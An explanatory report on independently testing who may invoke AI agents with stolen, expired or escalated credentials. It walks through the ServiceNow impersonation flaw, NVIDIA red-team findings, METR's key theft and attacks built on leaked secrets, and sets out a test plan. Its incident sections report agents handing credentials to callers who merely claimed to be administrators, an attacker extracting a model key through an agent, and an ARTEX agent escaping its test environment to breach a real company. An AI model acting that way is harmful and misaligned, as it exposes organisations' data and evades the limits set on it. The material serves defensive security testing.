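# Independent testing of AI agent access controls with stolen or escalated credentials

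## What decides who may invoke an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on other computer systems, such as looking things up, sending messages and changing records, often with little human supervision. Organisations that run agents have to control who can start them. To test those controls independently, an outside team, with the organisation's permission, tries to start agents using credentials that should be rejected. A credential is anything that proves an identity or a right to a computer system, such as a password, key, certificate or token (a string of characters that a sign-in service issues after checking someone's identity). The testers' credentials may be stolen, expired, borrowed from another system, or escalated to give more access than they should.

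Permission to invoke an AI agent amounts to permission to use its tools and data, except where a later check restricts access. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a program that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of a task over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or other agents. If such an agent can reset passwords, then anyone who can give it tasks can, in effect, reset passwords too. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools dating from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

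Invoking an agent means starting it or giving it a task. People can invoke an agent through a chat window, and other programs can do so through a programming interface. An automatic trigger can invoke an agent when an email arrives, and one agent can invoke another. An invocation control checks whether a given caller may invoke a given agent for a given action. A company may have a sound control on the chat window but none on the email trigger. An organisation's agent access layer consists of all the invocation controls in front of its agents and the identity systems those controls rely on.

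### One request to a helpdesk agent

Suppose a company's IT helpdesk runs an agent that can read the staff directory, search old tickets, reset passwords and restore access to business applications. Maya, a clerk in accounts, comes back from a long leave and finds that she can no longer log in to the expenses system. She asks the helpdesk agent, through the company's chat program, to restore her access.

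Maya signed in that morning with a password and a code from her phone. This step is authentication, which proves who a caller is. The sign-in service then gave the chat program a token in her name. Security engineers call the person, program or agent in whose name a request is made the principal. Here the principal is Maya, even though the chat program sends the request.

The chat program passes Maya's request and the token to the service that hosts the agent. An invocation control there examines the token and applies the company's rules: current employees may invoke the helpdesk agent, contractors may not, and only managers may use it to grant someone an application they never had. Maya is an employee asking for access she used to have, so the control lets her request through. This step is authorisation, which decides what a proven identity may do. A caller can prove who she is and still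 have no right to what she asks for. People often confuse authentication with authorisation, and Surapani and colleagues warn against this because the two fail in different ways.

The agent's language model reads the message, finds Maya's record and proposes a call to the expenses system. According to Surapani and colleagues, a model's choice of tool does not authorise the call, and separate software has to decide whether it goes ahead. The call also needs a credential. The company can give the agent a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, with the right to restore anybody's access. Alternatively, Maya can lend the agent some of her own rights for this task, which is called delegation. The call then goes out as the helpdesk agent acting for Maya.

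Finally, the expenses system checks again, and should confirm that the credential is valid and covers this operation on this record. The value of this check depends on the information it receives. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check between the model and the target system, and find a trade-off. A check close to the model has plenty of context about the task but enforces weakly, since a tool call may bypass it. A check at the target enforces reliably, but often the only information available there is which credential made the call. If that credential belongs to the service account, the expenses system cannot distinguish Maya's request from anyone else's.

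### What a token is good for

Maya's token is very likely a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that anyone who has it can use without proving control of a secret key. If a thief copies Maya's token from a log file and presents it, the helpdesk agent's invocation control receives exactly what it would have received from Maya. Stronger designs tie a token to a key that the holder must also have, which makes a copied token much less useful. With a plain bearer token, protection depends on keeping the token secret and limiting what it gives access to.

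Four limits do most of that work.

| Limit | What it restricts | On Maya's token | If no system enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kinds of action the token covers | Using the helpdesk agent, but not changing its settings | An ordinary employee's token opens administrative functions |
| Audience | The systems that should accept the token | The helpdesk agent alone | A token for the room-booking app also starts the agent |
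| Expiry | How long the token works | One hour | A token from an old log file still works months later |
| Revocation | Whether the token works after someone cancels it early | Security staff cancel it when Maya reports a stolen laptop | The thief carries on until the token expires |

The one-hour figure follows Jones and Hardt, who recommend token lifetimes of an hour or less. They also say a server should return one error for a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, and another for a valid token that doesn't grant enough access for the request. The separate errors help anyone who later needs to work out which control refused a request.

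Revoking a token is harder than the table suggests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference that the receiving system has to look up with the issuer every time, so a cancelled token fails at the next lookup. In the other, the token is self-contained, and the receiver reads the rights from it without contacting the issuer. Cancelling a self-contained token at the issuer changes nothing at the receiver unless the two have some extra channel between them, which the standard leaves undefined. Short token lifetimes are the usual substitute. Even in the lookup design, a cancellation can reach some servers before others.

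Sign-in services often issue a long-lived refresh token alongside the short-lived access token, and a client uses the refresh token to fetch new access tokens. After an administrator cancels Maya's refresh token, the thief can keep using the current access token until it expires, unless the service also supports cancelling access tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that an incident-response tool could send to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

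Agents add points where an access check can be missing, because a request passes from chat program to agent to tool. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires every tool server to verify that a token was meant for that server, and forbids passing a received token on to another service. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, made authorisation as a whole optional, so a tool server can comply fully with that revision and have no access check.

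### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose Maya, a clerk in accounts, asks the helpdesk agent to reset the finance director's password. If the agent acts with her rights, the directory refuses because she may not reset a director's password. If the agent acts through a shared service account that may reset any password in the company, the directory checks the agent's permissions instead of Maya's and resets the password. With the shared account, only the invocation control can stop Maya, and it must do so before the request reaches the directory.

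*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for an agent to act with the caller's rights. Under impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from Maya to the system it calls. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both Maya and the agent. Either would have protected the finance director. Delegation also leaves a better audit trail, because an investigator can later tell what Maya did herself from what an agent did for her.

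A helpdesk agent needs some rights that its callers lack, although limiting it to the caller's rights would be simpler. Maya asked for help because she could not restore her own access, and an agent with only her rights could not restore it either. Making sure that the agent uses its extra rights only for the purposes that justify them is an old and difficult problem.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how the confused deputy problem arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates code. Its engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so they let it write files in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the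 operating system checked the compiler's rights instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and its own licence to write in the system directory. It could not specify which authority to use for each file. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it used its own powers on behalf of someone who lacked them. A helpdesk agent on a shared account has the same problem, except that the finance director's password is at risk instead of the billing file.

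Hardy wanted each request to carry its own permission. The user would give the compiler a reference to one output file, which would both identify the file and carry the right to write to it. In the helpdesk case, the agent would receive, along with Maya's request, a credential that can only restore Maya's access to the expenses system. Hardy also considered having the compiler check for the billing file's name, which is equivalent to giving the agent a rule never to touch directors' accounts. He rejected this because the billing file was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to amend the compiler each time another appeared.

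Token exchange is a partial solution. A service that receives a token can trade it for a narrower one to use on the next system. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. They warn that if the exchange does not check who is making the trade, anyone who holds a compromised token can turn it into others. An exchange without this check is another entry point in the agent access layer.

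In practice, access systems often lose track of the person an agent is acting for. Surapani and colleagues examine the access systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and conclude that these can identify the calling agent and restrict its tools, but that the downstream service sees the agent's identity without the limits of what a person delegated to it. They reviewed the literature and did not test the platforms, and careful customers may well do better. Still, the standards are unsettled. McGuinness (2026), in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to record that an agent acts for a particular person. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public how to handle such delegation.

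### The wrong caller, the overreaching caller and the misled agent

If an employee who left in March can start the helpdesk agent in June with his old token, expiry or revocation has failed and the wrong person has invoked the agent. A flaw in ServiceNow's workplace software also let in the wrong people, because outsiders could pose as legitimate users. Theft is less clear-cut, because if someone copies an employee's bearer token and uses it within the hour, every check may have worked as designed. Testers then still need to find out what the token gives access to and how fast anyone can cancel it.

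Maya's attempt on the finance director's password is a different failure. Her identity is genuine and she may invoke the agent, but not for this purpose. If the attempt works, it is privilege escalation, which means she has gained rights beyond those granted to the identity she started with. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classic directions. Horizontal escalation reaches another ordinary user's resources, as when Maya reads a fellow clerk's expense claims. Vertical escalation reaches higher privileges, as when she makes herself an administrator.

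Prompt injection can make an agent follow an attacker's instructions even if the attacker has no access to the agent and nobody misuses a credential. For example, a supplier's email to the helpdesk might contain text written as an instruction to the agent. When an authorised member of staff asks the agent to summarise the day's tickets, the agent reads the email and does what the text demands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this to the way language models predict the next piece of text, which doesn't separate instructions from data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but may only ever reduce the risk with a language model.

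Some researchers group all of this together. Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires as privilege escalation, which includes prompt injection, and Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorisation. This grouping suits tests less well, but it makes sense for designing defences. If the directory enforces the rights of the person the agent is acting for, planted text cannot obtain more than that person could.

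In a typical injection test, the agent is already running on a valid credential. The testers plant hostile text and count how often the agent obeys it, but they never test whether the invocation control refuses a bad credential. An agent could get a perfect score by ignoring every planted instruction and still start for anyone with an expired token. The two weaknesses also need different repairs. Ordinary code can check a token's date correctly every time, so accepting even one expired token is a defect that someone can fix. Resistance to injection is measured as a rate, and David C points out that attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

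Chu states a stronger claim as a theorem, that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem depends on Chu's division of agents into seven layers with separate trust boundaries. Real systems are less neatly divided, so the theorem supports separate tests but does not prove that they are necessary. Likewise, if a company's agents reject every bad credential, that result does not show how a hostile email would affect them.

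A credential-abuse test is an authorised attempt to invoke agents with credentials that the agent access layer should reject, either for every action or for the one being attempted. For each credential, the testers check whether a control rejected it. If none did, they determine which agent started and what it could read or do.

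## What has happened when these controls failed?

In October 2025, an outsider who knew an employee's email address could start AI agents on the company's ServiceNow system in that employee's name. Employees use ServiceNow's software to order hardware, file support tickets and get help from chatbots. Aaron Costello, who leads research at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw while doing research and reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October. It is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

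### How an email address was enough

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows workflows that developers write in advance, such as resetting a password. Employees can also use it from other programs, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, through a programming interface. ServiceNow then has to establish which program sent a message and which employee wrote it, and AppOmni describes a separate check for each. The program presents a fixed secret, which works as its password. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person on Slack to a ServiceNow account, and the rest of the conversation runs with that account's rights.

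When ServiceNow added AI agents, it also added connections that let outside agents give them tasks. Both checks were weak on these connections. ServiceNow had shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer's system where the connections were active. The auto-linking required only an email address. If Maya's employer had used ServiceNow, an outsider who knew the shared secret could have made requests as Maya by giving her address, or as an administrator by giving the administrator's. Her employer's login page and second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have given no protection, because the caller never had to log in.

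Costello thought these two weaknesses would have done little damage by themselves. A caller with only the secret was still an unidentified outsider. An impostor with the secret and a colleague's email address could message support staff under that colleague's name, which is useful for fraud, but the replies went somewhere the impostor did not control.

The same interface also gave access to the AI agents, which made the flaw severe. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent, deployed or not, if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people had generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with the AI features switched on. Callers needed a ServiceNow account to use ServiceNow's dedicated interface for outside agents, but they could reach the same workflow through the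 chatbot interface without one. Someone who inspected only the dedicated interface would have found a working control.

One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped with the application could create records in any table of a customer's database. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator, had this agent create a user account with administrator rights, and then logged in to that account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but this did not protect the customer because the impostor could confirm the changes himself.

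In the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow classified the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. This describes the example agent well but the other two failures less well, because an agent with limited privileges would still have started for the wrong person.

### What the repair left open

ServiceNow replaced the secrets, removed the example agent and released corrected versions of the two affected applications. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the update reached most of the systems ServiceNow hosts on 30 October, a week after Costello's report. Customers who run the software themselves had to install patches. ServiceNow publicly disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026.

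ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database rated it at 9.8, according to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry with added data. Both scores count as critical, and they differ partly because the two bodies used different versions of the scale. The scores reflect how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much harm could follow, not whether anyone had exploited it.

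As of January 2026 there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" two days after publication. But exploitation would have been hard to detect. Costello told TechInformed that investigators cannot tell from the conversation logs whether a user was an impostor. In those logs, an attack might look like a company's own administrator asking for a new account. Investigators would need other clues, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

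ServiceNow has confirmed the central claim, that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do, and it credits Costello with the discovery. The details about the shared secret, the email matching and the route to a new administrator account come from AppOmni. There is little reason to doubt the mechanism, which AppOmni documents closely. Its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date is harder to accept, because AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. Costello also told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they all received the example agent by default. He presumably meant all customers with the AI agents application, since the example agents came with it.

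Costello calls ServiceNow's changes "point-in-time fixes". They removed one secret and one overpowered agent, but customers' own code and third-party products may contain the same design choices. A customer could install every update and still build a new connection that accepts an email address as proof of identity, or a new agent that can alter any record.

AppOmni recommends that companies require a second proof of identity whenever someone links an outside account to a ServiceNow account. The check works only if the option is selected in the settings and the linking script carries it out, so a reviewer who reads only the settings could wrongly conclude that the check is in place. AppOmni also advises companies to approve agents before they go live and to switch off agents that nobody uses. While the flaw existed, an unused agent that was still active was as easy to start as one in regular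 use.

An impostor could have bypassed stricter login rules because the agent's rights were broad enough to change the rules meant to restrict it. If a company had required every user to log in through its single sign-on page, the impostor could have told the agent to open another way in.

### Agents that anyone on the network could use

Some agents have no control over who can invoke them beyond the company's network login. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on about six months of testing by the chipmaker's AI red team, employees who attack AI systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The team tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously, and most took requests through chat. The most common failure was a lack of control over who could access the agent.

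The team found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials and were open to any authorised user of the internal network. Authentication had worked, but nothing checked whether a user was authorised to access what an agent's credentials could reach. In Maya's company, a colleague in marketing could have used such an agent to read anything Maya's credentials gave access to.

The testers could often also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. They found access and refresh tokens stored in plain text where the agents ran. Even where the network blocked outgoing connections, they could often get the agent to disclose credentials in the chat. Anyone who obtains a credential this way can use it without the agent, and blocking access to the agent afterwards does not revoke the credential.

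The safeguard the testers encountered most often was a written instruction for the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to check the first one's inputs or outputs. When the testers claimed to be administrators or to be debugging, the agents regularly complied without requiring a credential. NVIDIA concludes that companies must enforce access outside the model, and reports that agents which did not respond to unauthorised users were significantly harder to test.

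NVIDIA recommends that companies admit only named users to each agent and match the agent's permissions to those of the person invoking it. It also recommends that an agent that needs a credential for a task use a short-lived token with narrow rights, and that the company revoke the token when the task ends. These recommendations are general, and NVIDIA does not describe how anyone repaired the agents that failed.

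The NVIDIA post does not report how many agents the team tested or how many lacked access control, so "most common" could mean nine agents out of ten or four out of twenty. Because the ranking comes from people who attack agents professionally, it is useful for deciding what to test first, but not for estimating how many companies have the problem. NVIDIA's staff did the testing and wrote the account, and the post names no outside party that checked it.

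### A login that switched itself off

In March 2026 an attacker found an agent that was open to the entire internet. It belonged to a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. According to METR's account of the theft (METR, 2026), the researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server and managing them through a web dashboard whose code an AI model had written. The dashboard was publicly reachable by design, but visitors were supposed to sign in with a Google account first.

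A fault in the code silently disabled the sign-in check, and the dashboard stayed open for several days. Engineers say that such a control "fails open", meaning that it lets everyone through when it breaks. A control that fails closed would have locked out the researcher, who would have noticed at once.

METR suspects the attacker was searching newly registered websites for hastily built AI tools. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent to reveal the key it used to reach its AI model, and the agent did. The attacker also set up a separate way back into the server. The stolen key gave access to METR's general account with a model developer, and the attacker used it for about three weeks.

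The attackers used roughly $600,000 worth of credits, which METR had received free from the developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this figure is the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss. The stolen key covered only publicly available models, and METR believes no sensitive information was taken.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed for so long. Its evaluations normally use large volumes of model output and produce many strange errors, so staff were used to both. Not everyone could see on the internal usage dashboard when the provider was rejecting requests because of heavy use. And because the credits were free, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on this kind of key. The sign-in check failed first, but the lack of monitoring and spending limits made the theft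 much larger.

Once staff realised that the usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They shut the server down, revoked all the researcher's access and replaced every credential on it. METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal machines and introduced a security review for applications that researchers want to make public. It also extended its monitoring and added spending alerts to keys where it could. It has since made its credentials expire sooner and narrowed some permissions.

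METR's outside security consultant, Calif, validated METR's findings and did its own search for further damage. METR's account is therefore better supported than NVIDIA's, although METR hired Calif and published the account itself. METR also had reason to play the incident down, since AI companies trust it with unreleased models. It showed the post to several of those companies before publication and says their feedback led to some minor wording changes. Even so, it published unflattering detail about how long the theft went unnoticed.

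### Where attackers get working credentials

Organisations often give testers a working credential at the start of a credential-abuse test. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is a realistic starting point, because real attackers often hold working credentials.

Programmers sometimes write passwords, keys and other secrets directly into code that they publish on GitHub, a code-sharing website. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. When it retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. These figures come from Help Net Security's article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can*, which is written in GitGuardian's voice.

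GitGuardian profits from alarm about leaks, and its count covers secrets of every kind, an unknown share of which could start an AI agent. The retest is more relevant here because it suggests that owners often fail to revoke leaked credentials, even after several years.

Deleting a leaked secret from the code does not help much, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions. GitGuardian tested this with ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. The researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated code collection, some of them in old versions and side branches. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when asked only for a general security assessment. One key it recovered had been deleted in the version right after the one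 that added it. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test did not show what happens after an agent finds them.

ARTEX's developer released the penetration-testing tool in July 2026 for authorised testing. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups quickly adopted it. Microsoft found that attackers had used it since August to search GitHub for secrets, enter companies' cloud systems with the ones that worked, and steal more keys, including keys to AI services. In one researcher's evaluation, an ARTEX agent also escaped its test environment and breached a real company.

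In the case that drew the most attention, Microsoft observed an AI agent find an application's leaked secret on GitHub and use it to sign in to a company's cloud system as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from the vault where the company kept its other secrets. Some of its first requests failed, but it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five minutes describes this one case and is not an average.

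Press accounts disagree about whether that agent was running on ARTEX. GitGuardian's article treats the intrusion as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. In either case, the same control failed when the company's cloud system accepted, as designed, a valid secret that the owner had let leak and had not revoked. Microsoft advises companies to replace stored secrets, where possible, with identities managed by the cloud platform, so that programmers have no secret to leak.

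A larger attack in October 2026 allows a direct comparison between guessing passwords and using stolen credentials. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's automated guessing targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations. The guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes, and account lockouts stopped nearly all the attempts.

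The group also held stolen credentials for several cloud applications made by ConnectWise, a software company whose customers had connected those applications to their own Microsoft systems. It used them to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations. Huntress, a security firm, saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, with more than 300 successful. The protections around human logins did not apply because the credentials belonged to programs. How the group obtained them is still unknown.

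At one organisation, an application added itself to the most powerful administrator role, an example of vertical escalation. The attackers also added new secrets, set to expire in 2028, that would have stayed in place if only the stolen credential had been cancelled. ConnectWise suspended the affected services and began restoring them in phases.

Limits on what an identity may do can still help after an attacker has signed in. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 controlled two service accounts and used one to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-stealing operations in 35 minutes. The group deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted. Locks and deletion protection blocked some of the other operations, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*. One account's secret had appeared in a public GitHub post,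 but Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker got in that way.

Attackers also collect credentials in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud system and used an AI coding chatbot to build a set of agents there. The suspect compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google separately found an attacker's server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. Google also found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account had more than doubled during 2026, which suggests that buyers value access to AI systems for its own sake.

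These reports show that working credentials are plentiful, that attackers use them quickly and that owners revoke them slowly. None describes an attacker using a stolen credential to start a victim's own AI agent. At METR, the attacker invoked the agent first and stole the key through it. A stolen key to an AI service may only let an attacker run a model at the owner's expense, while a stolen service account with permission to invoke a helpdesk agent would also give the attacker that agent's tools. The attacker's access depends on what the credential opens in a particular organisation, which published counts of leaked secrets do not record.

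The table sorts the cases by the control that failed. ServiceNow appears three times because three controls failed there.

| Failed control | Case | What a caller could reach | Repair | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the calling program | ServiceNow: all customers had the same secret | The chatbot interface, as an unidentified outsider | ServiceNow replaced the secrets | AppOmni |
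| Authentication of the person | ServiceNow: an email address was enough to link an account | Active agents, with the impersonated user's rights | ServiceNow released corrected versions; AppOmni advises a second proof of identity | ServiceNow confirms the impersonation; AppOmni supplies the detail |
| Authentication of the person | METR: the sign-in check failed open | An agent, its model key and credits worth about $600,000 | METR replaced the credentials and now reviews public applications | METR, with checks by its consultant Calif |
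| Authorisation to invoke the agent | NVIDIA's internal tests: anyone on the network could use some agents | Other employees' credentials and whatever they open | General recommendations only | NVIDIA |
| Limits on the agent's rights | ServiceNow: an example agent could create any record | A new administrator account | ServiceNow removed the agent | AppOmni |
| Secrecy and revocation of credentials | Microsoft's five-minute case: a leaked secret still worked | A company's stored secrets | No specific repair reported; Microsoft advises managed identities | Microsoft, through press accounts |
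| Secrecy of credentials and limits on an application's rights | ConnectWise: stolen application credentials | Customers' cloud systems, including the top administrator role at one | ConnectWise suspended the services | Microsoft and Huntress, through Tom's Hardware |
| Limits on a service account's rights | Storm-3168: two compromised service accounts | Cloud storage, which the attacker largely deleted | No specific repair reported; Microsoft advises narrower permissions | Microsoft, through Biometric Update |

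## What does an independent credential-abuse test consist of?

A credential-abuse test compares what an agent access layer does with what it should do, so the organisation has to write down the correct behaviour before testing starts. Much of the procedure comes from ordinary penetration testing. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers alternate between discovery and attack because the access they gain in one attack often gives them something new to try. They report throughout the test and at its end.

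The NIST guide is older than today's AI agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025) is written for them. The Alliance, an industry body, produced it with the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The guide sorts attacks on agents into twelve categories. The first, authorisation, includes testing whether an agent rejects spoofed credentials and gives up temporary rights after a task. The guide excludes traditional application testing, such as tests of authentication and machine identities. A credential-abuse test has to cover these as well as the agent's authorisation, so it has to draw on both guides.

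The steps below combine them.

| Step | Who controls it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents and every way to invoke them | The organisation supplies the list and the testers look for omissions | An inventory |
| Write down who may do what | The organisation | Expected results, fixed before the first attempt |
| Choose the identities to abuse | The testers | A list of planned attempts |
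| Issue test credentials | The organisation | Accounts and tokens made for the test |
| Make the attempts | The testers, within agreed safety limits | A timed log of every attempt |
| Collect the records | The organisation holds them and the testers read them directly | What the access layer, the agent and the target system each did |
| Check whether anyone noticed | The testers, with a few managers who know about the test | A list of alerts and how long each took |
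| Report | The testers | Findings, each tied to a failed control |
| Repair | The organisation | Changed code, settings or procedures |
| Retest | The testers | Results of the same attempts after the repair |

### Sixty combinations

The inventory has to list entry points as well as agents, because a list of agents alone would have left out the chatbot route into ServiceNow's agents. Testers look for forgotten entry points, such as an old chatbot connection or an email address that still triggers an agent, and report any they find.

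Testers also record what each agent can do once it starts. In *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), ZwillGen, a US law firm that also tests AI systems, describes mapping an agent's tools, permissions and connections before any attack. The firm often finds at this stage that the agent can do more than its product team intended.

In this invented example, Maya's company has three agents. The helpdesk agent restores access and resets passwords, the expenses agent files claims and answers questions about them, and the payments agent pays claims that a manager has approved. All three run on a rented platform that other companies also use. People and programs can invoke them through chat, an API, email or another agent.

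The testers choose five identities: a clerk with the same rights as Maya, a finance manager, the payroll program's service account, a former employee, and an employee of another company on the platform. With four entry points and three agents, these make 60 combinations. The company decides that its controls should allow 12 and refuse 48. The table shows which agents each identity may invoke through each entry point.

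| Identity | Chat | Programming interface | Email | Another agent | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Helpdesk, expenses | None | Helpdesk | Expenses | 4 | 8 |
| Finance manager | Helpdesk, expenses, payments | None | Helpdesk | Expenses, payments | 6 | 6 |
| Payroll service account | None | Expenses, payments | None | None | 2 | 10 |
| Former employee | None | None | None | None | 0 | 12 |
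| Other company's employee | None | None | None | None | 0 | 12 |

The people responsible for each agent should fill in this table from what the business needs. If an engineer copies it from the current settings, the test will compare the settings with themselves, and a mistaken permission will count as correct. Staff may also find cells they can't fill in because nobody ever decided, for example, whether the payroll program may start the helpdesk agent. They need to decide before the attempts begin, because otherwise the company can call a surprising result intended afterwards.

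The testers also try the 12 permitted combinations, because a broken server that refuses everyone would get a perfect score on the 48 forbidden ones. If the finance manager can start the payments agent through chat and the clerk can't, the refusal is probably specific to the clerk.

The test needs at least sixty attempts, because permission to start an agent doesn't extend to everything the agent can do. The clerk may ask the helpdesk agent to restore her own access, but not to reset the finance director's password. Each permitted combination therefore needs its own list of permitted actions. Each forbidden combination may need several attempts, such as one with an expired credential and another with a credential meant for a different system.

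### Starting with a credential in hand

In an assumed-breach test, the organisation gives the testers a working credential at the start, as if they had already stolen it. Scarfone and colleagues describe an older form of this, in which testers play a malicious insider who starts with roughly the access of an ordinary employee and tries to gain more.

Testers receive a credential on the first morning mainly so that they can spend the whole test on the access layer. Without one, they could spend weeks sending fake login pages to staff or searching old code for a leaked key. They might learn nothing about the agents if they failed, and success would show that the company's credentials can leak, which the evidence from GitHub already makes likely.

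This shortcut doesn't weaken the test, which checks whether the access layer refuses the requests it should and what a caller can reach when it doesn't. A bearer token is the same whether a thief or an administrator copied it, so an invocation control handles both copies the same way. An organisation that wants to know how easily someone could steal a credential needs a separate test.

The shortcut weakens the test if the testers get more than a thief would have. To save trouble, an administrator might register their laptops as trusted company devices or exempt their accounts from the second login step. Scarfone and colleagues mention that an organisation can set its monitoring systems to ignore the testers' network addresses where that suits the test's goals, but doing so here would make it impossible to check whether anyone noticed the testers.

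For the same reason, the testers start from the first accepted request and try to gain greater rights, rather than counting that request as a failure.

How the organisation creates the credentials affects what the test covers. For the former employee, it can set up a fictional member of staff, let the testers sign in and keep a copy of the token, and then have the personnel department process a resignation in the usual way. If an engineer disables the account by hand instead, the test covers a procedure that may never be used when real employees leave. For the other company's employee, the testers can rent their own space on the platform, so no real customer is involved.

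Scarfone and colleagues also advise creating a new administrator account for each tester and removing it after the test. The same practice makes sense for ordinary accounts. If two testers share the clerk's account, nobody can later tell which of them started an agent, and if they borrow the real Maya's account, her work will appear among the evidence. When a test includes attempts from both outside and inside the company, Scarfone and colleagues put the outside ones first, before the testers have learned things an outsider wouldn't know.

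### Six kinds of attempt

The testers make a request with a valid credential, check that it succeeds, and then repeat it with one thing changed. The table lists six changes to try, with invented examples.

| Attempt | Example | Control that should refuse | Repair if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked or expired credential | The former employee's token, after the resignation | Revocation or expiry check | Look up each token with its issuer, or shorten token lifetimes |
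| Credential meant for another system | The clerk's room-booking token, presented to the helpdesk agent | Audience check | Accept only tokens issued for that agent |
| Low-ranking user, high-ranking action | The clerk asks for a new password for the finance director | Authorisation for the action | Check the caller's rights outside the model |
| Another customer's identity | The other company's employee asks about expense claims | Separation between customers | Tie every credential to one customer and check it on each request |
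| Used approval | A manager's approval of one payment, presented for a second | Approval check | Tie each approval to one action and let it work once |
| Borrowed authority | The clerk gets the expenses agent to start the payments agent | Authorisation at the second agent | Pass on the person's identity and check it |

Revocation takes time, so the company has to state in advance how soon it should take effect. If its tokens are self-contained and last an hour, for example, the former employee's token may work for the rest of that hour by design, and the testers should try it at intervals until it stops. Even if it stops on time, the company can decide that an hour is too long. Testers also need to revoke a credential while an agent is in the middle of a long task, because a system that checks the token only at the start would let the task continue. Huang also recommends testing whether an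 agent gives up temporary rights when its task ends or it moves from one cloud service to another.

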